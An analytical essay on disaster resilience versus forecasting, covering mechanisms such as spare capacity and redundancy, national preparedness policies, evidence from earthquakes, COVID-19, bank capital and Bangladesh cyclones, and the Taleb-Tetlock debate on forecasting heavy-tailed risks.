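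Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks, in a 2012 book with that title. Muscles grow stronger under strain, and flying becomes safer after a crash if investigators find the cause. Taleb's formal test concerns variation. If $f(x)$ measures how well something does under a stress of size $x$, it is antifragile over a range of stresses if

$$\frac{f(x-d)+f(x+d)}{2} > f(x)$$

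So it does better under a mixture of milder and harsher stresses than under a steady one. A china cup does worse under the mixture, because one fall from a metre does more harm than two falls from half a metre.

Things that gain from shocks do so only up to a point. A muscle, for example, tears under too much strain. Those who benefit may also not be those who were harmed. The Space Shuttle became safer after each of its two accidents, but the benefit went to later crews. An antifragile system often relies on some of its parts breaking, as in Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, and a shock that destroys the whole system leaves nothing that could gain from it.

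### Seven ways to prepare for an unknown shock

Most resilient systems combine a few mechanisms, and each has a drawback when nothing goes wrong. Wildavsky, quoted in Forbes ASAP, wrote that a resilient system "may not do so well in good times".

Spare capacity is the simplest form of resilience. IIASA's *Why disaster risks are systemic and co-evolutionary* (2026) describes how Dutch authorities stopped relying on ever higher dikes after floods on the Rhine and Meuse in 1993 and 1995. Their Room for the River programme moved dikes back, restored floodplains and dug bypass channels. The extra room works whether the water comes from heavy rain or melting snow. The programme cost more than €2 billion, and the land set aside for floods can't be built on even in dry years.

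Redundancy means having a second way to do the same job. The 1989 earthquake near San Francisco brought down part of the Bay Bridge, which stayed closed for a month, but commuters could still take a ferry or a train through the tunnel under the bay. They would have had the same alternatives if a fire or a ship had closed the bridge. Short stresses that redundancy works only if the backup fails independently, which is not the case for two emergency pumps in a room that floods. A backup costs money and, less obviously, can add risk. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warn that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with the others, sometimes in ways that create new dangers.

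Separation keeps a failure in one part from spreading to the rest. Holling describes an experiment with predatory mites and the plant-eating mites they hunt. When the mites could move freely around their enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the researchers added barriers that slowed movement, both kinds persisted, because mites from one area could resettle another where they had died out, whatever the cause. Separation also protected Quebec's power grid in August 2003, when a blackout spread across Ontario and the north-eastern United States and cut off about 50 million people. Most of Quebec kept its electricity because the links between its grid and its neighbours' do not pass on such disturbances. But barriers also keep out help. Texas has few links to other grids, so it could import little electricity when extreme cold shut down many of its power plants in February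 2021. More than 200 people died in that storm.

Diversity protects against a fault that every copy of something shares. Wildavsky argued in 1979 that a country should not rely on any one source of energy, because solar power might turn out to be vulnerable to a change in climate and nuclear power too costly or dangerous. Before the Fukushima accident, nuclear reactors supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity, and by May 2012 the country had shut them all down. Power companies made up most of the difference by burning more gas and oil, and customers used less. They could have done the same if a design fault or a uranium shortage had closed the reactors. In normal times, a country with diverse energy sources has to maintain several kinds of plant, and it gives up the savings from building many copies of one design.

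Early detection gives governments more time to respond, and people can often see that something is wrong before they know what it is. In 1981 Sandra Ford, who handled requests for rare drugs at the US Centers for Disease Control, noticed that doctors were ordering unusual amounts of a treatment for a rare pneumonia, for patients with no known reason to have the disease. This was one of the first signs of AIDS, about two years before scientists identified the virus. Early detection takes staff time and produces false alarms. If officials check 1,000 hospitals every day, and one in 1,000 looks suspicious by chance, they will have about one false alarm a day to investigate.

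Fast repair reduces the total harm from a disaster. The 1994 Northridge earthquake brought down parts of the Santa Monica Freeway in Los Angeles. California offered the contractor, C. C. Myers, $200,000 for each day it finished early, and the company reopened the road in 66 days instead of the 140 in the contract. In 2007 a burning petrol tanker destroyed a freeway ramp in Oakland, and the same company replaced it in under a month. The cause of the damage made little difference to the builders. If a shock removes a share $d$ of some service, and the service recovers at a steady rate over $T$ days, the total loss is $dT/2$ days of service. A city that loses 80% of its electricity and takes ten days to restore it loses four days' worth. Halving the repair time reduces the loss as much as halving the initial damage. But fast repair is expensive, and the bonus for the Santa Monica Freeway came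 to nearly $15 million.

People on the spot also need the authority to improvise. In July 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. The designers had thought this so unlikely that the pilots had no procedure for it. With help from an instructor who was aboard as a passenger, they steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Training people to that standard is expensive, and people allowed to depart from the rules may do so badly, as the operators at Chernobyl did.

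Nathaniel Cooke's EA Forum introduction to disaster research describes the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some systems need two opposite kinds of organisation. In a complex system, operators need the freedom to deal with small failures themselves, because distant managers can't understand them in time. In a tightly coupled system, where a fault spreads with no slack to slow it, someone at the centre has to react quickly for the whole system. Perrow thought people should abandon systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, a view other scholars consider too fatalistic.

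### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers often break risk down into three factors. The hazard is the harmful event, such as an earthquake. Exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is how badly the event would harm them. Nathaniel Cooke adds people's capacity to cope and the emergency response, and warns that the formula is a way to see what a risk consists of, not an equation for calculating it. Still, a simple version shows why it appeals to planners:

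$$\text{expected deaths per year} = p \times N \times v$$

Here $p$ is the annual chance of the hazard, $N$ is the number of people exposed and $v$ is the share of them it would kill. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a major earthquake each year, and 10,000 people live in old stone houses where 5% of them would die. The expected toll is five deaths a year. If the town strengthens the houses so that only 1% would die, the expected toll falls to one death a year. Strengthening the houses cuts the expected toll by 80% whether the annual chance of an earthquake is 1% or 0.01%.

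Only $p$, the chance of an earthquake, needs a forecast. The town can count its residents and inspect its houses today, and it can start changing how many people live there and how safe the houses are. The chance of an earthquake still affects whether the work is worth the money, but not how much safer the houses become.

Hazards that people create are a little different, since nobody is exposed to them until someone builds them. If a hostile AI system more capable than people would expose everyone on Earth, Nathaniel Cooke suggests asking which steps would lead from no exposure to complete exposure, and where someone could stop the process. Refuges on remote islands could reduce exposure to a pandemic.

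Higher dikes make the land behind them look safe, so people build there and exposure grows. More generally, hazard, exposure and vulnerability change one another, so multiplying separate estimates of them can mislead, according to a 2026 article reported on by IIASA, a research institute in Austria. Its lead author, Alexandre Dunant, says that a scientist in the 1970s could have sketched today's climate in broad terms, but would have struggled to foresee how exposure and vulnerability changed. A planner who looks decades ahead therefore has to forecast exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard.

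Vulnerability also depends on the hazard. Many traditional houses in Kobe had heavy tiled roofs that typhoon winds could not easily lift. In the 1995 earthquake, the weight of those roofs helped bring the houses down. Strengthening a building against one danger can weaken it against another, so owners still need some idea of which dangers to expect.

### What governments have adopted

By 2018 resilience had become part of policy in the United States, the European Union, China and the United Nations, according to IRGC (2018), a Swiss risk research centre. Officials say that they cannot predict many disasters, and that the same shelters, ambulances and warning systems are useful in most of them. They also say that countries increasingly depend on one another's power, food and data, so a local failure can spread. For natural hazards, Lodge (2009) describes the resulting decision as how to divide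 spending between defences, such as flood barriers, and dealing with the aftermath.

The Stafford Act, the main US federal law on disaster relief, covers natural catastrophes and "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", as quoted in the Rachel Carson Council's *Natural Hazards, Disasters, and Post-Disaster Assistance in the United States* (2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises local governments to write one plan for the tasks that most emergencies share, such as warning, evacuation and shelter, and to add annexes for particular hazards. Officials call this all-hazards planning. ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service for hospitals, also uses this approach in its material.

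In March 2025 President Trump ordered a national resilience strategy. The same order called for a review of infrastructure policy, meant to replace the all-hazards approach with a "risk-informed" one that returns to ranking particular threats. It also gave states, local governments and individuals more of the responsibility for preparing.

Britain published its Resilience Framework in December 2022, after COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The framework has three principles: a shared understanding of the risks, prevention where possible, and a role for the whole of society. The Resilience Action Plan followed in July 2025, a year after the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the country's reliance on a single pandemic scenario. The plan commits the government to keep assessing how resilient the country is, help the public and businesses prepare, and strengthen public services. Some of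 the largest sums it cites are for specific threats, including £4.2 billion for flood defences and about £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Britain also kept its register of specific risks, so it is pursuing resilience alongside targeted prevention.

The European Commission published its Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025, with 30 main actions and an explicit all-hazards approach. The Commission wants households to keep enough essential supplies for at least 72 hours, whatever the cause of the disruption. It also proposed larger stockpiles, minimum standards for services such as hospitals and telecommunications, and a joint assessment of the risks facing the EU. A month later, a power cut hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day. Nobody knew the cause that afternoon, but people who had torches, cash and battery radios could still use them.

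A 72-hour kit would help much less in an emergency that lasts for months. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different* (Roberts and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, finds that catastrophes generally have more severe consequences, cover larger areas and last longer than ordinary disasters. It identifies eight factors that can help emergency managers recognise early that an incident may become catastrophic. It also provides questions for managers to ask when planning and during an incident, and suggests training.

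Some of the usual mechanisms fail when a disaster is very large or long. A county hit by a tornado can borrow ambulances from the next county, which is a cheap form of spare capacity. In a pandemic or a very large earthquake, the neighbours need their own ambulances. As a disaster drags on, repair crews become exhausted and stocks run out. A plan that has worked in a hundred ordinary disasters may therefore be a poor guide to how a state would cope with a catastrophe, and managers who rely on it need to notice quickly that their situation is different.

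Resilience also changes what counts as success. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told a conference in June 2026 that emergency managers used to treat disasters as random and rare, but now assume they will happen and try to "fail safer". Kayyem measures success by the harm avoided, for example if 4,000 people die in a disaster rather than 100,000 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

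Under this standard, officials get credit for strong buildings and fast ambulances, which a count of prevented disasters would leave out. But nobody can observe the 100,000 deaths that did not happen, so someone has to estimate them, and an official who overestimates them will look more successful. The standard also suits earthquakes and hurricanes, which nobody can stop, better than nuclear war, where even a well-managed response could leave millions dead.

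## Does resilience reduce the harm from disasters nobody predicted?

Researchers estimate how much harm preparation prevents by comparing places that prepared with places that did not. The comparison is fair only if the places faced about the same shock and were otherwise alike. Real disasters rarely meet these conditions, and the best-known comparison falls well short of them.

### Chile and Haiti in 2010

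A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti on 12 January 2010. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, struck Chile. No one had predicted either. The figures below come from Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*, except for the shares killed, which are calculated from them.

| | Haiti | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 222,570 | 562 |
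| People in the affected region | 4.5 million | 13.7 million |
| Share of them killed | 5% | 0.004% |
| Income per person, 2009 | $674 | $10,142 |
| Government effectiveness, world percentile, 2009 | 3 | 85 |

Estimates of the Haitian toll differ by a factor of about seven. The government later raised its figure to 316,000, a household survey led by Athena Kolbe put the toll at about 158,000, and a report commissioned by the US aid agency USAID estimated between 46,000 and 85,000. For Chile, *Chile the Latest in a Decade of Deadly Quakes* (Amico, 2010) reported more than 700 deaths in the first week, but the official toll eventually fell to about 525. Even on the lowest estimate, the Haitian earthquake killed about 1% of the people in the region, 250 times the Chilean share.

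Building codes are the usual explanation for why Chile fared better than Haiti. After a magnitude 9.5 earthquake killed 1,655 people in 1960, Chile raised its standards for concrete and changed other building practices, according to ENR's *Chile's Quake Damage Mitigated by Past Lessons*. An engineer quoted in Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti* considered the new codes comparable to California's. Haiti had gone almost 250 years without a major earthquake and had almost no enforced standards. Scientists knew about the fault, but the officials and builders who considered natural hazards thought about cyclones. The seismologist Roger Bilham, quoted in *Magnitude seven times two*, said the deaths followed "many decades of unsupervised construction".

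But the two earthquakes also differed in ways unrelated to preparation. Haiti's was shallower and struck 25 km from the capital. MPR News' *Tale of two quakes* (2010) reported "violent" to "extreme" shaking in eight Haitian cities and towns, including Port-au-Prince, and nothing worse than "severe" in any Chilean city. Florida International University's figures rate the shaking in Port-au-Prince as "severe", the same as in the Chilean city of Concepción, but list three nearby Haitian towns as "extreme". The ground under Port-au-Prince is also less stable. Giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, which shake a larger area but do not knock down walls much more effectively. The factor of 500 in energy therefore greatly exaggerates how much worse Chile's earthquake was for buildings.

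Chile was also about 15 times richer per person. In *A study in contrasts* (The Christian Science Monitor), the economist Matthew Kahn cites his own study of many countries, which found that richer nations suffer fewer deaths from a similar shock. He suggests several possible reasons, including governments that can enforce codes and people who can afford newer homes. We can't tell from two countries that differ in wealth, government, soil, distance and building codes how much each difference mattered. People also chose this pair after the event because the contrast was striking.

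The February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, is a fairer comparison with Haiti's. It was shallow, struck near the city centre and shook parts of the city violently. It killed 185 people, about 0.05% of the city's population, which is between a twentieth and a hundredth of the Haitian share. But it was also smaller and shorter than Haiti's earthquake, and New Zealand is rich. Comparing buildings within Christchurch avoids these differences in national wealth and shaking. One office building accounted for 115 of the deaths, and an official inquiry found that its design had not met the building code.

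Building codes protect against only some of the harm an earthquake causes. EARTH Magazine's *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's* reported that about half of Chile's casualties came from the tsunami, though later counts put the share lower. Chile's tsunami warning system had serious faults, and strong buildings did little to protect people on low ground by the sea.

### The preparedness index and COVID-19

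The pandemic provided a better test in one respect, because researchers had graded countries' preparedness before it began. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average was 40.2, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country was fully ready. The United States ranked first, with 83.5, and Britain, whose main pandemic plan was for influenza, ranked second.

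Early studies found that countries' preparedness scores did not predict which of them would do well against COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths per million. Scores were also only weakly related to how soon countries detected their first case, which depended mostly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, most of which are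 rich.

These studies could show that the index had not predicted reported deaths in the first months, but they provided little evidence about whether preparation saved lives. Countries with good laboratories count more of their dead. They also tend to be richer and so have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. In Haider and colleagues' analysis, each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate. The virus also reached countries at different times. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the correlation between score and death rate among major European Union countries and Britain was 0.52 early on, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

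Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both age and undercounting in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, and divided them by the number a country would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

$$\text{comparative mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}$$

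Here $u_i$ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group $i$, and $p_i$ is the number of people in that group. Suppose the rate is 0.05% for people under 65 and 2% for people 65 or older. A country of a million people would have 2,450 expected deaths if 100,000 of them were 65 or older, and 5,375 if 250,000 were. If two such countries each had 4,900 excess deaths, their ratios would be 2.0 and 0.9, although their crude death rates would be identical.

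Before researchers adjusted for age, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, and the link remained after allowing for national income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports the same reversal. Higher scores went with slightly more reported deaths at first, and with no clear difference after correcting for missing data. After also correcting for age, each 10-point rise went with about 10% fewer deaths, though this effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

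Ledesma and colleagues report a serious weakness in their reanalysis. Most African and Asian countries have no reliable count of all deaths, so statisticians have to estimate them with models. The result above relies on estimates from one American institute, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). The relationship disappeared when the World Health Organization's estimates or those of *The Economist* were used instead. In countries with low scores, IHME's death estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's, a large enough difference to change whether poorly prepared countries appear to have done worse. Three of the study's authors worked at NTI, and a fourth had helped to lead the index.

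The results depend on which factors a study adjusts for. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME's estimates but adjusted for more factors, including body weight, smoking and altitude. Across 177 countries, it found no meaningful link between any of 12 preparedness measures and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries whose people had more trust in one another and their government had fewer infections and, among middle-income and rich countries, more vaccinations. If the link between trust and infections is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections. But it is far from certain that the link is causal, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

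Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the modelling. Countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened and mostly lost statistical significance when they analysed rich and emerging economies separately. The index may therefore mainly reflect wealth and good governance. The comparison of Chile and Haiti has the same problem. However, each group contains few countries, so the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit of preparation. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, also found a strong link between excess mortality and income, and adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of the countries he selected.

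The American result is easier to explain than the pattern across countries. NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* pointed out that the United States had ranked 175th of 195 on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. Neither weakness was apparent from its overall score of 83.5. On Ledesma and colleagues' measure, the country ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, three island countries that could control who entered, had some of the lowest ratios.

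NTI also argued, correctly, that capacity is not enough if a government fails to use it. But this makes the index hard to refute, because any well-prepared country that does badly can be said to have wasted its capacity. The evidence rules out the early suspicion that preparation made things worse. It is compatible with a moderate benefit, or with none beyond the effect of wealth and good government.

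### Vaccines designed for an unknown virus

A more convincing success came from mRNA vaccine technology, which was not developed for any single disease. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce one protein of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise the virus. To target a new virus, manufacturers change the instructions and keep the rest of the product and most of the factory, a reusable system called a platform. Companies had been working on mRNA platforms for years before COVID-19, for diseases such as influenza and Zika.

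Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence around 10 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design on 13 January and gave the first volunteer a dose 63 days later. Regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines in December, after trials showed they prevented about 95% of cases of illness. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years.

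Researchers disagree about how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines of all kinds prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the figure at 2.5 million up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. Both estimates come from models that must assume how many people would have caught the virus and died without vaccination. Even the lowest of these figures is far larger than the death toll of most disasters.

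Other factors besides the platform sped up the vaccines. Governments paid companies to run trials and build factories at the same time, and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly. Chinese companies used the century-old method of killing the virus and also had vaccines in use by the end of 2020, though these were less effective. Researchers had already learned from studying MERS, a related coronavirus, how to hold the crucial protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. That work prepared them for a family of viruses, which is broader than preparing for one disease but narrower than preparing for anything. No platform has yet produced an effective vaccine for HIV, which changes constantly and hides in the body's own cells.

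### Banks in March 2020

After the 2008 mortgage crisis, regulators required banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. At the largest American banks, capital rose from about 5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12% at the end of 2019. The next severe shock was the COVID-19 pandemic, which tested whether the extra capital helped against a cause the rules' designers did not have in mind.

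Large banks got through the COVID-19 crisis without a major failure. Companies that feared running out of cash borrowed close to half a trillion dollars from American banks within about three weeks. Lei Li, Philip Strahan and Song Zhang (2020) found that even the financially weaker large banks met this demand. They attributed this partly to strong capital and partly to money flowing in from depositors and the Federal Reserve.

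That second cause makes the result hard to interpret. The Federal Reserve bought about $1.5 trillion of government bonds between mid-March and early May 2020 and lent to markets that had frozen, while Congress sent money to households and firms. Many borrowers who would have defaulted kept paying, so most of the expected losses never reached the banks, and their buffers weren't tested much.

In June 2020 the Federal Reserve modelled how 34 large banks would fare in three possible recessions without stimulus payments or extra unemployment benefits. In the worst recession, the banks' average capital ratio fell from 12% to 7.7%, and several banks came close to the legal minimum. This suggests that most would have survived, but that many would have failed with 2009 levels of capital. However, these results come from a model run by the regulator that had set the capital rules.

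Comparisons between banks are better evidence because the banks all faced the same virus and the same rescue. Jose Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay (2021) found that American banks with little capital above the required level cut lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4% more per quarter than banks with plenty. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues found a similar gap in the euro area, even after allowing for the support measures, and some firms that could not borrow elsewhere cut jobs. Extra capital therefore helped the economy through a shock nobody had planned for.

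The same studies found that although regulators had intended banks to draw on part of their capital in a crisis, banks near the limit cut lending to avoid doing so. Some economists also think that a related rule, which limits a bank's total assets whatever their risk, made dealers less willing to buy government bonds when that market was failing. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed this rule for a year.

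### Cyclones in Bangladesh

The fall in cyclone deaths in Bangladesh is among the largest recorded reductions in harm from any hazard.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| April 1991 | About 138,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | About 3,400 to 4,200 |
| Amphan, 2020 | About 26 |

The meteorologists Neil Frank and S. A. Husain reported that more than 90% of people in the area hit by the 1970 Bhola cyclone had known it was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in strong buildings. There were few such buildings, and earlier alarms had turned out to be false, which mattered more than any lack of warning. In the following decades, Bangladesh's government and the Red Crescent built shelters, many of which also serve as schools, and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from house to house. About three million people left their homes before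 Cyclone Sidr and more than two million before Cyclone Amphan.

The totals exaggerate what this achieved, because the storms differed. The 1970 storm surge arrived around high tide and Sidr's around low tide, while Amphan came ashore mainly in India. The best evidence comes from a survey of 1,123 people after the 1991 cyclone, which avoids this problem by comparing people within a single storm. Nearly 22% of those who had not reached a brick or concrete building died, and nobody who had reached one did. The sample was not random, and people who reached shelter may have lived closer to it or been fitter, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

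Myanmar faced a similar hazard with little of this protection. When Cyclone Nargis hit the Irrawaddy delta in May 2008, about 138,000 people died or went missing, though India's weather service had warned the government about two days before. Bangladesh had both forecasts and shelters. Without a forecast, millions of people could not have reached the shelters in time, so its record is evidence for using the two together. Cyclones are also frequent there, so its record is weak evidence about disasters that nobody has seen.

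### Resilience measured across countries

The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Emerging trends in global resilience* presents the third edition of an index built from the World Risk Poll. The index covers 140 countries and scores the resilience of individuals, households, communities and whole societies.

The poll is valuable because it reaches places with few official statistics and asks people about their own lives. But PreventionWeb's *World Risk Poll 2024 report* (2024) explains that the index is based on people's circumstances and how they see the support around them. It does not count deaths or damage, so a high score does not prove that a country would lose fewer lives. Perceptions can also be wrong. The University of Leeds' *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026), which uses the same poll, reports that people who have lived through severe weather consistently see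 more risk but do not consistently feel better prepared.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *After the storm*, published in October 2026, has a stronger design. For seven disasters from 2022 and 2023, including the earthquakes in Türkiye and Morocco and the floods in Pakistan, it compares the regions struck with the rest of each country. If a struck region's resilience score falls by five points between two polls and the rest of the country's falls by two, the disaster probably accounts for the other three. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country, such as an election or a recession. However, the report measures how disasters affect people's resilience, so it doesn't show whether resilience reduces the harm.

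*How can countries prevent food crises after shocks and disasters?*, by the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, summarises a study of shocks and hunger published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers used more than ten years of data from several dozen countries and found that disasters did not have to increase hunger. Some countries, particularly in Asia, suffered more severe disasters than the rest of the world while their food security improved. The researchers concluded that a country's capacity for resilience mattered as well as its level of development.

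Comparing dozens of countries over a decade gives much better evidence than comparing Chile and Haiti. But nobody assigned resilience to these countries at random. A country with a fast-growing economy can build roads, grain stores and social insurance while its people also earn enough to eat better. Hunger would fall even if none of these helped in a disaster. A more persuasive test would compare places within one country that built these things at different times, for reasons unrelated to how poor they were.

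### What counts as resilience

This evidence concerns different kinds of resilience. Chile's building codes help structures withstand a known kind of shock, bank capital absorbs losses from almost any cause, and a vaccine platform produces a new vaccine after the shock arrives. These match different meanings in Woods's list, and a success for one is not evidence for the others. Some definitions are broader, such as the Global Nutrition Report's ambition of "bouncing forward", which includes shifting power structures. A government may have good reasons to shift them, but it is hard to say what result would show that doing so had failed to make a country resilient.

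Researchers have to measure resilience before a disaster to test whether it reduces harm. If they call a town resilient because it recovered quickly, its resilience can't explain the recovery. The 2019 edition of the health security index avoided this problem because it came out before the pandemic. Both Ledesma and colleagues and Jang and colleagues based their main results on the 2021 edition, compiled during the pandemic, but Ledesma and colleagues found almost no difference when they used the 2019 scores. Few other resilience scores have been followed by a large shock, and researchers who choose among dozens of indicators after a disaster can usually find some that fit.

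Resilience can also move costs onto the people a disaster harms. A family that stores three days of food, as the European Commission recommends, pays for part of the country's preparedness, and a poor family may not be able to afford the food. After Hurricane Katrina and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the New Orleans lawyer Tracie Washington objected to officials and journalists who praised the city's endurance. Posters quoted her as saying "Stop calling me resilient." She argued that people who are praised for surviving one harm are more likely to be left to cope with another.

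A country's average resilience scores can stay high while more of its people come to believe that the government does not care about them. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported that the share of New Zealanders who said their government did not care about them at all rose from 23% in 2021 to 30% in 2023. The country's scores for individual and household resilience stayed about the same and remained among the ten highest in the world. The change did not show up in those scores because they measure how well people can look after themselves, not how much help they can expect from others.

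## Does resilience make forecasting unnecessary?

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One adds hospital beds and repair crews, and would cut the loss from every kind of disaster by 30%. The other stockpiles masks and antiviral drugs, and would cut the loss from pandemics by 90% but do nothing about other disasters. If pandemics make up a share $s$ of the country's total expected loss, the general programme removes 30% of that total and the targeted one removes $0.9s$, so the targeted one is better only if $s$ is more than a third.

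The government can't estimate that share without a probability. Say a severe pandemic would cost $200 billion and all other disasters together cost an expected $6 billion a year. If the annual chance of the pandemic is $p$, the targeted programme wins when

$$\frac{200p}{200p+6} > \frac{1}{3}$$

which means when $p$ is above 1.5%. The government doesn't need to know whether the chance is 0.2% or 0.6%, because the general programme wins either way. But Marani and colleagues' range for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 0.27% to 1.9% a year, which leaves the choice open.

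We can calculate the value of a forecast that narrows such a range. Suppose the government thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5%. The average is 1.5%, at which each programme saves an expected $2.7 billion a year. If forecasters could find out which figure was right, the government would pick the general programme at 0.5%, saving $2.1 billion, and the targeted one at 2.5%, saving $4.5 billion. Its average saving would rise to $3.3 billion, so the forecast is worth $600 million a year. A forecast that only raised the estimate from 0.5% to 0.7% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would pick the general programme either way.

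Refusing to use probabilities doesn't settle the choice either. A planner who wants the best guaranteed result would pick the general programme, because it always removes 30% of the loss and the targeted one might remove almost none. A planner who minimises regret, as in robust decision making, would pick the targeted programme. Choosing the general programme would forgo 60 percentage points of loss reduction if pandemics made up nearly all of the loss, while choosing the targeted one would forgo only 30 if they made up almost none. That planner would switch to the general programme only if they were sure that pandemics made up less than two thirds of the loss, which would itself require a rough forecast.

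The claim that a general programme helps equally in every disaster is also a forecast. If the extra beds and repair crews were useless in a pandemic, the targeted programme would be the better choice whenever pandemics made up more than a quarter of the loss. A real government could split its budget between the two programmes, but the best split would still depend on pandemics' share of the loss.

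### Yes-or-no forecasts and heavy tails

The $200 billion figure in this example is harder to defend than the probability, because pandemics have a heavy tail. Taleb and Tetlock have argued for more than a decade about what forecasters can contribute to such problems. In 2022 Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo criticised single-number forecasts of heavy-tailed events and called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert*, and Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) responded in *The Probability Conflation*.

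Taleb's argument starts from the difference between how likely a disaster is to cross a threshold and how much harm to expect from disasters beyond it. If $P_K$ is the probability that the loss exceeds $K$, the expected loss from events above $K$ is

$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx$$

A yes-or-no forecast estimates only $P_K$. The first term, $K P_K$, treats every disaster as if it caused harm equal to the threshold. The second term adds the harm above the threshold, which can be most of the total when the tail is heavy.

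The probability of a catastrophe can fall while expected deaths rise. Suppose a change in weapons halves the chance of a war that kills more than a million people, from 10% to 5%, but raises the average toll of such a war from 2 million to 20 million. Expected deaths rise from 200,000 to 1 million. A forecaster who correctly reported only the lower probability would give the impression that the world had become safer.

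In 2023, Taleb and colleagues showed how an error in a probability can become a larger error in the estimated size of an event. Planners often work backwards from a probability, for example by asking how large a war they should expect once in a century. With Cirillo and Taleb's estimated exponent of 0.67 for wars, a probability that is wrong by a factor of 2 makes the estimated size wrong by a factor of about 2.8. A tenfold error in the probability, close to the gap between superforecasters' and specialists' estimates on AI, makes the size wrong by a factor of 31. An error that looks small on a scale from 0 to 100% can therefore mean a very large error in the estimated number of deaths. Taleb and colleagues concluded that decision makers should study the shape of the whole distribution and the process that produces it.

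Tetlock and colleagues replied that the programme had never tried to estimate tails. It came out of tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran to improve analysts' forecasts. The organisers chose questions about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as whether Syria's president would fall in 2013. They excluded questions so easy that everyone would get them right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (better) than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information.

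They also argued that the two programmes complement each other. A government that listens for warnings of disaster has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Better forecasters reduce the number of false alarms at any given level of caution, while Taleb wants governments to be more cautious. Tetlock and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical curves based roughly on tournament results:

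| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of harmless cases that would set off a warning. Suppose a government faces 1,000 possible threats, of which ten are real, and wants to catch 84% of the real ones. It would respond to about 495 harmless cases if it used superforecasters, and about 663 if it used ordinary forecasters. If each response cost $1 billion, the superforecasters would save $168 billion. But even with superforecasters, only about one alarm in 60 would be real.

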